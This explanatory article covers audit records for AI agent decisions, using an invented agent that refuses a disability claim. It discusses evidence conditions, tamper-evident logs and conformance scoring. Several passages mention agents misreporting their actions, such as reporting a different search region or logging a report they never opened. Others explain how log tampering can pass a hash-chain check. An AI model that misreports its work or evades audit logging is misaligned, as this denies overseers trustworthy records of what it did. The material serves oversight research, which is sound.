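# Retrospective audit records for AI decisions and their limits as oversight

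## What is a retrospective audit record of an AI decision?

A retrospective audit record is the evidence an organisation keeps of a single decision so that someone can examine the decision after it has taken effect. Courts, tax offices and insurers keep such records of decisions made by people. When software grants or refuses a benefit, an insurance appeal or a permit, the record may be an outsider's only way to find out how the result came about.

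An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions as well as writing text. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that call tools, query databases, delegate tasks and cause effects outside their own system. An agent's decision on one case, such as granting or refusing a claim, is called a determination. It becomes binding when it starts to change someone's rights, money or treatment, and until then it is a draft, even if it looks finished.

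The audit record of an AI decision contains the inputs, the steps, the stated reasons, the actions, any approvals and the outcome. The stated reasons may include a reasoning trace, the text in which many models write out their reasoning before answering. This trace is a different kind of evidence from the log of what the agent did. Ordinary software can log that the agent opened a medical file at 10:14, but a sentence such as "the medical file supports light work" comes only from the model, and it may or may not report what actually produced the answer. The degree to which a trace does report this is called its faithfulness.

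An auditor also needs to compare the record with a reference structure, which is a model of how to make a determination properly. The reference structure can be a required sequence of steps, a set of rules, or an expert's worked reasoning. Agreement between the two at a given step is called a match, and disagreement is called a departure. Sometimes the record lacks the information needed to tell whether the agent followed a rule, and the rule is then undecidable for that case.

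### An invented agent and a real sequence

Disability claims under US Social Security are a convenient example because regulation fixes the order of the reasoning in unusual detail. The Social Security Administration's *Evaluation of disability in general* (2025), section 404.1520 of title 20 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out five steps. The adjudicator takes them in order and stops at the first one that settles the claim. Between steps three and four, the adjudicator assesses "residual functional capacity", meaning what the claimant can still do despite the impairment. The agency's operating manual presents the same sequence as plain questions in *Sequential Evaluation of Title II and Title XVI Adult Disability Claims* (2024).

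| Stage | Question | Answer that ends the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: current work | Is the claimant doing "substantial gainful activity"? | Yes: not disabled |
| Step 2: severity | Does the claimant have a severe impairment, or combination of impairments, that meets the duration requirement? | No: not disabled |
| Step 3: listed impairments | Does an impairment meet or equal an entry in the agency's list, and meet the duration requirement? | Yes: disabled |
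| Remaining capacity | What can the claimant still do? | None; steps 4 and 5 use the finding |
| Step 4: past work | Can the claimant still do past relevant work? | Yes: not disabled |
| Step 5: other work | Given capacity, age, education and experience, can the claimant adjust to other work? | Yes: not disabled. No: disabled |

After the five-step evaluation, the Social Security Administration mails the claimant a written notice. Under the agency's *Notice of the initial determination* (2007), the notice states the determination, the reasons for it, its effect and the right to reconsideration. If the finding on disability goes against the claimant even in part, the notice must also set out the evidence for that finding.

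The sequence is still in use. *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 the agency revised its manual's guidance on step five for people who can do less than a full range of sedentary work.

The set order has exceptions. If the file has too little information about past work, an adjudicator may try step five before step four, and may refuse the claim there without a finding at step four. In certain situations, the manual also permits a fully favourable finding at step five without step three. A claimant who fits one of the special medical-vocational profiles counts as disabled before step five begins. A reference structure that only listed the five steps in order would therefore record departures in some lawful determinations.

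The agent in the example is invented. It reads a claim file, works through the sequence, writes a short reason at each stage and sends the notice. The Social Security Administration has announced nothing like it. FedScoop's *SSA seeks direction for new enterprise AI strategy* reports that the agency's most recent AI inventory lists a single agentic use, a tool for software developers that the agency has not yet deployed. But the example is not far-fetched, because the agency's chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, said in June 2026 that agentic AI is ready for mission use if agencies govern and test it, according to MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*.

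Suppose a former warehouse worker with a spinal disorder applies. The agent finds that the claimant is not currently working, has a severe impairment that does not match any on the list, and can do only sedentary work. It concludes that the claimant cannot return to the warehouse but can adjust to other work, so it refuses the claim at step five and mails the notice.

Binding effect begins with that notice. Under the Social Security Administration's *Effect of an initial determination* (1986), the refusal stands unless the claimant asks for reconsideration in time or the agency revises it. The claimant has 60 days from receipt of the notice, a period that the Social Security Administration's *How to request reconsideration* (2016) sets. The agency presumes receipt five days after the date on the notice, under the Social Security Administration's *Definitions*. (Those definitions also reserve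 the word "determination" for initial and reconsidered results, and call the ruling of an administrative law judge or the Appeals Council a "decision". The invented agent makes only initial determinations.)

### Before the decision, before effect, after effect

Before the agent handles the warehouse worker's claim, there is no determination to review, but a reviewer can read the agent's code and instructions and run it on test claims. Nian and colleagues describe a scan at this stage that flags actions with no logging or no place for an approval. Such a scan might show that the disability agent mails notices without giving an official a chance to stop them. Everything can still be changed, including the instructions, the tools, the format of the record, and the choice to use an agent at all. But a scan of code and settings cannot establish what the agent will do with a particular file.

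When an official reviews a refusal after the agent has decided on it but before the notice is mailed, the official has the real file, the findings and the reasoning trace, and can still correct the result. The review delays the claimant's decision and takes up the official's working time. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) distinguishes systems in which people can override an output from systems in which certain actions cannot execute without human judgment. Only the second kind makes review mandatory and so counts as approval before effect. In the first kind, the notice still goes out if a busy official does nothing.

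Seck's own design, Cognitive Core, has both kinds of route and assigns each determination to one of four tiers. Under "auto" and "spot check" the determination takes effect, while under "gate" and "hold" the system suspends it. A spot check examines a sample of determinations that already bind, so it belongs with retrospective audit even though it may happen only a few hours after the decision. Peltier describes the same practice when advising agencies to keep "sampling in production."

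The boundary between the second and third times is less sharp for an agent than the example suggests. The disability agent might request hospital records or book a medical examination long before it reaches an outcome, and those actions also have effects. Nian and colleagues therefore put their checkpoint before every action with outside effects. An approval step only before the notice would cover the refusal but not the earlier actions.

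After a determination takes effect, the reviewer has the whole record, including whatever happened after the notice. The Social Security Administration's *Conditions for reopening* let the agency reopen a determination within 12 months of the initial notice for any reason, within four years for good cause, and at any time for fraud and on certain other grounds. The reviewer can also have the agent changed for future claims. But Nian and colleagues point out that later reconstruction cannot add items that the system never captured, or make a record tamper-proof in retrospect.

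Someone must also have a reason to look at the record. Seck uses the term "silent error" for a wrong determination that takes effect without being flagged for human review. If the agent wrongly refuses the warehouse worker's claim, and the worker assumes the refusal is correct and lets the 60 days pass, nothing would normally prompt anyone to review the file.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

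Nian and colleagues distinguish three things that people loosely call "accountability". In their terms, accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the agent's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

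The invented agent could be auditable without ever being audited, if it logs every finding in a form that nobody can alter but nobody opens the log. It could also be audited without being auditable. If an inspector reviews a hundred refusals for which the agent stored only the outcomes, the inspector will be unable to determine, for most of the rules, whether the agent followed them.

Nian and colleagues' main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, since they define auditability as the evidence that accountability needs. Their useful point is that this evidence must be created while the agent works, before anyone knows which claims will be disputed.

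### One determination, a model, a company

An audit of one determination checks whether the claim went through the required steps on the evidence in that case. An audit of the model examines how the agent behaves over many claims, for instance whether it does worse when the impairment is mental rather than physical. An audit of the company or agency examines who tested the agent, who approved its use and what happens to complaints.

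Much of the earlier work on AI auditing concerns models and organisations. Nian and colleagues review several frameworks, including SMACTR, a 2020 procedure by which a developer audits its own development process, and find that they do not cover what happens when a model takes actions, delegates and interacts with outside services. Some record-keeping schemes are also too coarse for auditing individual decisions. One scheme they discuss logs events such as the start of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the completion of deployment. From that log, an auditor could perhaps establish which version of the model refused the warehouse worker, but would learn very little about the refusal.

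Publishing the rule is not enough either. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountable Algorithms* that people can read a rule in full and still wonder whether anyone applied it in their own case, and conclude that transparency about a rule does not replace reviewing particular decisions.

They also say that reviewing particular decisions can miss discrimination, which is a property of a rule across many people and seldom shows in one person's file. Their example of the other method is a study in which testers all used the same bargaining strategy, and car dealers still gave women and minorities worse prices than white men. Reviews that depend on complaints also miss errors in people's favour, because people do not contest them. A claimant whom the agent wrongly finds disabled, for example, has no reason to ask for the record.

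The two kinds of audit can feed each other. In April 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs reported that 8,000 automated pension and fiduciary decisions or letters left out favourable findings and summarised the evidence incompletely, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. A reader with the case file could have found such an omission in a single letter. It takes a comparison across letters to recognise a fault in the system. (The department says that a trained employee, and not AI or automation, decides every disability claim.)

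### Where the idea comes from

The argument for relying more on later accountability than on prior control predates language models. In *Information Accountability*, a 2007 MIT technical report, Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues argued that debates about online privacy and copyright had focused too much on restricting access to information. The main example in a 2008 article of the same title is Alice, the mother of a chronically ill child, who reads about the illness online and is then rejected for a job. She suspects that a background check marked her family as a large health-care expense. According to the article, the harm lay in how the employer used the information. Hiding her reading would have protected Alice only by cutting her off from other parents, whereas a record of how the employer used the data would let someone check that use against the rules.

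The model for this was American credit reporting. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets credit bureaus collect and analyse data widely but limits what lenders and employers may use the results for. Anyone who turns a consumer down must identify the specific data behind the decision, and the consumer can see the file and demand corrections. Weitzner and colleagues wanted computer systems to support the same process with three components: logs of how information is used, a common language for writing policies, and tools that check the logs against the policies. These correspond closely to an audit record, a reference structure and a comparison between them. The article treats credit reporting as a success but gives no figures on how many errors consumers found or had corrected.

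In that article, accountability also included penalties. The newer definition from Nian and colleagues ends with the verdict and the assignment of responsibility, so an agent system could meet it even if nobody remedied a wrongful refusal.

Kroll and colleagues carried the idea over from the use of data to automated decisions. They distinguish work done in advance to establish that a process behaves as expected from review once decisions exist, and they want the first to guarantee that the second can function. Their basic standard is procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker announces a set of rules and applies it consistently in each case. It has four parts:

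- The same rule produces every decision.
- The operator fixes the rule, and reliably records it, before knowing whom it will affect.
- A reviewer can reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs.
- No interested party controls any random input.

A process can satisfy all four and still apply a bad policy, as they acknowledge. They also explain that advance checks will never be enough on their own, because legislators leave laws vague and courts fill in the details one dispute at a time. Legislators do this because they cannot agree, cannot foresee every case or want others to experiment. A programmer therefore has no complete specification to comply with and should aim for a system that others can review.

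Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, turned this into a procedure for a single contested decision. The organisation writes its legal duties into a formal "compliance contract", an early reference structure. Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The contract turns a vague standard, that prices be "comparable to previous years' prices", into one that a machine can check: the price range of a fare tier may not differ by more than 30% from that tier's average on the same route and day over the previous five years. When a customer contests a price, the organisation uses the recorded inputs, the relevant facts at the time and the version of the algorithm then in use to check whether the decision complied with the contract. It could check every decision this way, but Aler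 Tubella and colleagues expect that to be slow and expensive. They suggest that it may be cheaper to check only the contested decisions and pay the sanctions for violations, but this comparison leaves out the losses of people who never contest.

Language-model agents create a problem for both schemes because they may not repeat a decision when rerun. Kroll and colleagues want decisions that a reviewer can reproduce, and Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest recomputing a decision where full records are impractical. But Peltier, in the remarks MeriTalk reports, calls agentic AI "nondeterministic". A second run on the warehouse worker's file might follow different reasoning or reach a different result, so it cannot replace evidence the agent didn't store during the first run.

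## What must the record contain before an audit can reach a verdict?

Because a second run of the agent may come out differently, an auditor of the warehouse worker's refusal depends on whatever the agent stored during the first. Nian and colleagues work out what that evidence has to be by starting from the verdict that an auditor should be able to give. They write it as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

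Here $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is the context in which it happened, $\nu$ is the finding that the action complied with a stated rule or violated it, $r$ is whoever was responsible, and $\sigma$ is the record's protection against alteration. A complete verdict on the warehouse worker's case might be that the agent mailed a refusal, on its second attempt and after an official approved the text; that this complied with the office's rule on approvals; that the agent acted on a claim from the intake system; and that nobody has changed the log of these events since. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, so an audit has five conditions.

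### The five conditions

An auditor must be able to reconstruct the agent's actions, which takes more than a list of them. Nian and colleagues measure coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity, the average share of necessary details preserved for those actions. Suppose the disability agent takes ten relevant actions on a claim and logs all ten. Reconstructing each action requires five details, but the log stores only two, the name of the tool and the time. Coverage is then 1 and fidelity is 0.4. The auditor can tell that the agent queried a hospital database at 10:14, but not which patient it asked about or what the database returned.

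The record must also cover the whole run, including failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers to other software. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of an agent that emails customer data. Its log contains a database query followed by an email, but omits the policy check that blocked a first version and the human approval of the second. Without those events, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get round the check. The framework measures the share of phases recorded and, separately, the amount of activity in the missing phases, because a single missing phase might contain one step or a thousand.

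If a log contains no approval, either nobody approved the refusal or nobody logged the approval, and the measures cannot distinguish the two cases. Explicit markers for the start and end of each phase might help, but Nian and colleagues treat the problem as open.

Several components can share responsibility for an action. If the disability agent delegates the question of past work to a second agent, which looks up job descriptions in a commercial database, a log of the lookup may identify only the second agent. Under the framework, an action is fully attributed only when the record contains the whole chain, from the component that acted back to the person or system that started the work.

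Evidence must also stay intact, and there are four levels of protection. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. Level 1 is an append-only log, so people can add entries but not delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 links the entries with hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

A run counts as auditable when the measures reach thresholds that the deployer chooses. The framework gives no guidance on where to set them, so an agency could make almost any agent count as auditable by setting them low. Nian and colleagues argue informally that no sixth condition is necessary, since each part of the verdict already has a condition. Their argument depends on what the verdict is supposed to contain, and the formula does not include whether the warehouse worker can actually do sedentary work.

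### Undecidable rules

Finally, the rules must be checkable from the record. Nian and colleagues consider only structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. An example is a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval. The result of checking a record against a structural rule is complied, violated, or undecidable, which they write as $\bot$.

Let $F_\pi$ be the fields that a rule $\pi$ needs, let $S_\pi$ be the steps of the run that could supply them, and let $\hat F(s_i;\mathcal L)$ be the fields about step $s_i$ that survive in the record $\mathcal L$. The rule is decidable only if

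$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s_i \in S_\pi} \hat F(s_i;\mathcal L)$$

If even one necessary field is missing from every relevant step, the inclusion fails and the rule is undecidable. The paper that proves this describes the result as not deep, but it has a practical consequence. Whoever designs the log decides which rules can later be checked, and logging more events of the same kind does not supply the missing field.

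Suppose the disability agent logs every finding, every document it opened and all of its reasoning, but the mail system dates the refusal notice when printing it and never sends that date back. At least three Social Security rules depend on the date: the claimant's 60-day limit for requesting reconsideration, and the agency's 12-month and four-year limits for reopening the case. With the presumed five days for delivery, a notice dated 2 March gives the warehouse worker until 6 May to request reconsideration.

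If the agency later rejects the worker's request as late, or reopens the case after a year, an auditor with this record cannot tell whether the agency was entitled to do so. Across a thousand such claims, each rule would be undecidable in every case.

The proposition is slightly too strict for rules with exceptions. For example, an adjudicator may skip step four only when the file has too little about past work. If the log has no field for the state of the work history, an auditor cannot tell whether any claim that skipped step four complied with this rule. If a claim has a recorded finding at step four, the auditor can see that the exception was not used and does not need the field. The proposition holds for such rules only if the necessary fields may vary from case to case.

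Nian and colleagues summarise a record by the share of rules it makes decidable. If the agency had 20 rules, the missing date would lower that share from 1 to 0.85. Every rule counts equally, so a rule about the layout of the notice weighs as much as a rule about who may refuse a claim.

Even a complete set of fields is not enough if the checking software cannot express the rule. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tried to express 49 policies from a public library for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Chernov's original rule format, which compared one field with one value, could express 3 of them. Most of the policies applied to every item in a collection, for instance requiring every program's image to come from an approved source. After Chernov added rules of that kind, the format could express 28. The other 21 needed counting, arithmetic or more complex text matching.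 The extended format could express only 8 of 35 conditions in example policies for Cedar, a language for access permissions.

Benefit rules often apply to every item in a collection. To check the rule "The agent must consider every medical report in the file", the auditor needs a list of the file's contents and a way to express "every".

Rules that depend on meaning are even harder to decide from a record. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer, and leaves open which rules of this kind a record could ever decide. The finding that the warehouse worker can do sedentary work, which largely determined the outcome of the claim, raises a question that also depends on meaning.

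### Evidence from current agents

Nian and colleagues support the framework with three studies, all of which use tools that they developed themselves.

For the first, they scanned the code of six public agent projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Their scanner reads code without running it and looks for known security weaknesses. It produced 617 findings, of which it rated 269 (44%) critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

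The scan is only indirect evidence about auditability. If a tool will run whatever the model sends it, the record of its actions is unlikely to be trustworthy, but the scan did not examine whether an auditor could get an answer from any of the six projects. The count of 617 is also better read as warnings than as faults. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, an automatic filter classed 615 of the 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges.

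The second study measures the delay added by recording each action as it happens. A program called Aegis intercepts each call the model makes to a tool, extracts its text, scans it for signs of risk and applies the policies. Then it allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed record of the result. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. At the median rate, a claim that needed a hundred tool calls would take about a second longer, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, with a false-positive rate of 1.2% on 500 harmless calls.

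This is good evidence that speed does not justify an incomplete record. The figure does not include the time a person spends on a held call, which for a benefit refusal would be at least minutes. Aegis records the component that made the call but not the full chain of responsibility behind it. Because the 48 attacks were a selected set, the perfect score is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

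The third study is about missing logs. An agent's text often ends up in emails, reports and other companies' systems, which strip out information about its source. The study's method slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor who holds the keys can then use statistical traces in the surviving text to estimate which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents working together, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent.

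In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, correct attribution was only 22% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. If the measure is simply the share of correct guesses, random guessing among four to six agents would score 17% to 25%, but the other methods' lower scores suggest that the measure is stricter.

The method also works only if someone installed the signal beforehand. It might identify which agent wrote a paragraph of the refusal notice, but it cannot show whether the agent opened the medical file or followed a rule, or whether someone edited the log. The tests also did not include deliberate attempts to remove the signal.

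Nobody has yet combined these pieces in a complete audit. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not audited a single deployed agent with known violations all the way to a verdict. All their evidence also comes from open-source projects, while a benefits agency would more likely buy a commercial product.

### Hash chains and signatures

Levels 2 and 3 of the integrity scale use hash functions. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common SHA-256 function. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, a tiny change produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

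Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use this in a small open-source logging library, which works as follows:

1. The first entry takes a fixed value, "GENESIS", as its "previous hash".
2. The software combines the content of the entry with the previous hash, computes the SHA-256 fingerprint of the two together, and stores it with the entry.
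3. The next entry takes that fingerprint as its own previous hash, and so on down the log.
4. An auditor later recomputes every fingerprint from the beginning. The library reports how many entries it checked and the position of the first one that does not match.

In symbols, $h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$, where $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function.

Suppose entry 7 of the warehouse worker's log gives the remaining capacity as "sedentary work", and a manager later changes it to "light work" so that the refusal looks safer. The new text no longer matches the fingerprint in entry 7. If the manager replaces that fingerprint too, the fingerprint in entry 8 no longer matches, because it depends on the old one. To hide the change, the manager has to recompute the fingerprint in every entry from 7 onwards.

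Someone who controls the whole log can do that quickly, and the rewritten chain will pass the check. Digital signatures make this harder. The logging system signs each fingerprint with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce a new one. If the agency under audit holds that key, the signatures protect the log against outsiders and most of the staff, but not against the agency. One remedy is to give the latest fingerprint to someone outside the agency, and Ojewale and colleagues mention external timestamping services for this purpose.

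An outside copy also exposes a simpler form of tampering, cutting off the end of the log. A chain without its last ten entries is still valid, so an auditor can detect the missing entries only by knowing from another source where the log should stop. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated it, but for entries missing from the end, this is true only if the auditor has that information.

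None of these techniques can establish that an entry was true. The fingerprint covers whatever the system wrote, so if the agent logs that it considered a consultant's report it never opened, the chain will preserve the false entry. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log has a similar weakness, because the signature protects the log only from that moment on and somebody may have edited it before.

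Agents sometimes record false entries. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn. Their remedy is a second set of logs that the agent cannot alter. One program records every message between the agent and its tools, another every command to the operating system, and a third every change to files. After the run, a script compares these logs with the agent's own account and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1, based on how many actions the agent invented, hid or misdescribed.

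This would catch a disability agent that falsely claimed to have opened a report, but it would not establish whether the agent's stated reasons are true. Vispute and Kadam plan to measure the scores across real investigations but have not yet published any.

### Four formats for the record

The five conditions don't specify the record's layout, and several groups have proposed their own. Ojewale and colleagues call theirs an audit trail, and Vispute and Kadam call theirs the Agent Execution Record (AER). *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording the reasoning behind an agent's commitments. Chernov's Brain API is a software layer that chooses among several ways to meet a request and records the choice. The proposals differ mainly in what a single record describes.

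| Format | What one record describes | What it could add to the warehouse worker's file | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trail (Ojewale and colleagues) | An event in the life of a model, such as a training run or an approval | The agent's version and settings on that day, and who approved them | A working library |
| AER (Vispute and Kadam) | One run, step by step | The agent's stated purpose, observation and conclusion at each step | Preliminary use; evaluation planned |
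| TRACE (Chang and Chang) | One claim and the support for it | The evidence for and against "can adjust to other work" | Worked examples only |
| Brain API (Chernov) | One choice among alternatives | The options that the software rejected, and why | Ten recorded decisions |

Nian and colleagues found the audit trail too coarse for single determinations, but it does record decisions by people, which agent logs often lack. Each approval or waiver has its own entry, with its owner, the reason and any limits on its scope. A stricter version for high-risk systems could require an approval before any entry for a completed deployment. For individual requests, the library stores fingerprints of the request and the response, with an optional short preview. An auditor could use the fingerprint to confirm that a copy of a refusal notice is genuine, but could not reconstruct a notice that the agency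 had lost. This protects the claimant's medical data but leaves the auditor with less evidence, and nobody has established how much an agency can redact before an audit fails.

The AER records reasons during the run because the same action can serve different purposes. Vispute and Kadam's example is an agent that investigates a database failure by checking whether each machine is accepting connections. The agent might be working through the system layer by layer, or it might have recognised a code in the error message, and the log of actions would be identical in both cases. So at each step the AER has the agent state why it is acting, what it observed and what follows. The final conclusion also lists the rejected explanations, each with a pointer to the step that ruled it out.

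Those pointers let a reader check a reason against the evidence. The worked example fully complies with the format but partly fails this check. Its stated reason for rejecting a network failure is that step one found all machines reachable. But step one only looked up the machines' addresses, which does not test whether anything can reach them.

Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. Vispute and Kadam use a stylised case to estimate that recording a ten-step investigation takes 25 to 130 kilobytes, which would come to at most 130 gigabytes for a million claims.

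TRACE is stricter and allows no lasting change without a record. The disability agent could not mail its refusal until the record for "this claimant can adjust to other work" had passed a format check and carried a verdict. One possible verdict is to defer, in which case the record lists the missing evidence, such as a recent test of how long the worker can sit. Any program that acts on the record must treat an incomplete one as a reason to hold back, and must add its own action to the record afterwards. This gives agents a good incentive to keep complete logs, since an agent that writes no record cannot act. But a language model may write much of the record, so a claim can pass the format check and still have poor support. Chang and Chang reply that typed fields at least make the model's output checkable, but they have not yet tested how reliable the checks are.

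Chernov is the only one of the four to compare a format with an existing kind of log. The test used six questions that an auditor might ask with nothing but the record:

- Did the system admit the request?
- Which option did it choose?
- What else did it consider?
- Why did it reject each alternative?
- Was a compliant alternative available?
- Can the auditor re-derive the decision?

Brain API's record contained answers to all six questions for each of ten decisions. An ordinary admission log contained answers to two: whether the system admitted the request and, if not, why. The comparison favours Brain API because Chernov wrote the questions and because an admission system considers one proposal at a time, so it has no alternatives to record.

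The re-derivation worked for all ten decisions, but it only confirms that the system chose the highest-ranked option that the record marks as having passed the policies. If the software wrongly marked an option as passing, the re-derivation would reproduce the mistake. Chernov's prototype also omitted the context of the decision and the steps of the plan, and stored the request only as an identifier. Its records were still enough to answer all six questions, which suggests that those questions are easier than the ones a refused claimant would ask.

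Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, explains that many logs hold enough data to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the process was adequate, for example whether the right data was available and whether the model suited the task. Solozobov's format has six parts, including one for human overrides. By Solozobov's analysis, conventional rule-based software fills five of the six automatically, while AI agents fill none completely. This analysis is based on how such systems work, not on measurements. The results for Aegis suggest that the gap for agents depends partly on how people build them.

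### The legal duty to keep records

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk but prescribes very little of their content. Under the original text of Article 12, given in SpringLex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring by the provider after the system is on the market, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses it. These purposes all concern the system as a whole. The logs may help an auditor check one person's claim, but that is not one of their stated purposes.

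Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result (DATUREX, 2024). Article 12 has no equivalent list for an agent that decides benefit claims.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system (SpringLex, 2024). If a company runs the agent as an online service for a benefits office, the company and the office may therefore each hold only part of the record.

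Six months is also short for benefit decisions. An agency that kept logs for only six months but could reopen cases freely for 12, as the US Social Security Administration can, would have no log of the original decision for the second half of that window. The requirement that the retention period suit the system's purpose should prevent this, but what counts as suitable is open to dispute.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

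- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. A European counterpart of the disability agent would most likely belong here. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that product-safety law already regulates.

The Act still generally applies from 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The exception covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain all three articles on logs.

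One reason for the delay, according to the regulation's preamble, is that the technical standards are late. Providers need these standards because Article 12 is so general. ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1 are two standards projects that cover logging by AI systems, and the European draft also covers transparency and human oversight. Proposals for agent logs also circulate as Internet-Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, nobody has to follow it, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. For now, providers choose which fields to log, and a log that satisfies Article 12 could still lack the date on the notice.

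## How is an agent's reasoning compared with a reference structure?

Even if the disability agent logs everything an auditor needs, including the date on the notice, the auditor still has to compare the log with a reference structure. This can be a required sequence of steps, a set of rules about what must happen and when, a graph that links claims to evidence, or the work of other reasoners on the same case. The same log can score quite differently depending on the method of comparison.

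### A required sequence

Companies already check business records against prescribed sequences, for example to see whether each order went through the required steps. Researchers call this conformance checking. It needs an event log, which gives the case, activity and time of each event, and a model of the sequences the process allows (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025, *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*).

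The leading method produces an alignment, which pairs the logged steps with those of the allowed sequence that fits them best. Departures are either "model moves", which are steps the sequence requires but the log lacks, or "log moves", which are steps that appear only in the log. In the simplest version, all departures count equally, and the software searches for the alignment with the fewest departures.

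The warehouse worker's claim requires the six evaluation stages and the notice, seven steps in all. If the agent skips the assessment of remaining capacity and adds its own web search for sedentary jobs, its log still has seven events.

| Required step | Logged step | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current work | Current work | Match | 0 |
| Severity | Severity | Match | 0 |
| Listed impairments | Listed impairments | Match | 0 |
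| Remaining capacity | (none) | Model move | 1 |
| Past work | Past work | Match | 0 |
| (none) | Web search for sedentary jobs | Log move | 1 |
| Other work | Other work | Match | 0 |
| Notice | Notice | Match | 0 |

The alignment costs 2. To turn the cost into a score, Rehse and colleagues divide it by the cost of the worst case and subtract the result from 1. In the worst case nothing matches, so all seven logged steps are superfluous and all seven required steps are missing, which costs 14. The score, called fitness, is therefore

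$$\text{fitness} = 1 - \frac{2}{14} \approx 0.86$$

This fitness score looks high for an agent that skipped the finding on which the last two steps of the evaluation depend. The web search, which may have done no harm, had the same cost as the omission. Analysts can avoid this by setting unequal costs. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) justifies this by noting that removing some activities from a process is unproblematic, while removing others badly damages it. If the agency assigned a cost of 5 to a missing capacity assessment, the alignment would cost 6, the worst case would cost 18, and fitness would fall to 0.67.

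Very different logs can also have the same fitness. Suppose the agent takes all seven steps and adds none, but considers past work before it assesses remaining capacity. The lowest cost is again 2 and the fitness 0.86. This time two alignments have that cost, because the software can treat either the capacity assessment or the past-work step as the one out of place. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) notes that a log can have more than one optimal alignment and that one of them is often enough. One is enough to calculate a score, but an auditor who has to state which step went wrong needs to see both.

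Shortcuts in the reference cause a worse problem. The real evaluation can end with an award after step three if the impairment meets a listing. Suppose the reference allows both the full sequence and this early exit, and a more careless agent skips past work as well as remaining capacity. Its log differs from the full sequence by two missing steps and one extra, but from the early exit by only two extra steps. The software would therefore match the log to the early exit and report no missing steps, even though the agent refused the claim and the early exit applies only to successful claims. To prevent this, the reference model must include data as well as order, and allow the early exit only when the log contains a finding that the impairment meets a listing. Rehse and colleagues note that models can include data, staff and time limits, but that many techniques concentrate on order.

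Finding the best alignment can also take a lot of computation. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that the problem is NP-complete even for some very simple kinds of model, so no known method is fast in every case. For process trees, one of those kinds, the problem becomes manageable when each activity appears only once in the model. Checking against a short benefit procedure is therefore unlikely to be slow. Even so, Rehse and colleagues report that few organisations use conformance checking, partly because of the computing effort and partly because many have no process model to check against.

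### Rules and their weights

Agents can often complete a task properly in many ways, which makes it harder to list every allowed sequence. *MANTRA* (2026) instead generates checks that any compliant run must pass, such as a required call, a forbidden call or an order between two calls that depend on each other. In its example, an employee requests a monitor that is in stock, so a run that places a purchase order for one is non-compliant, whatever else the agent does.

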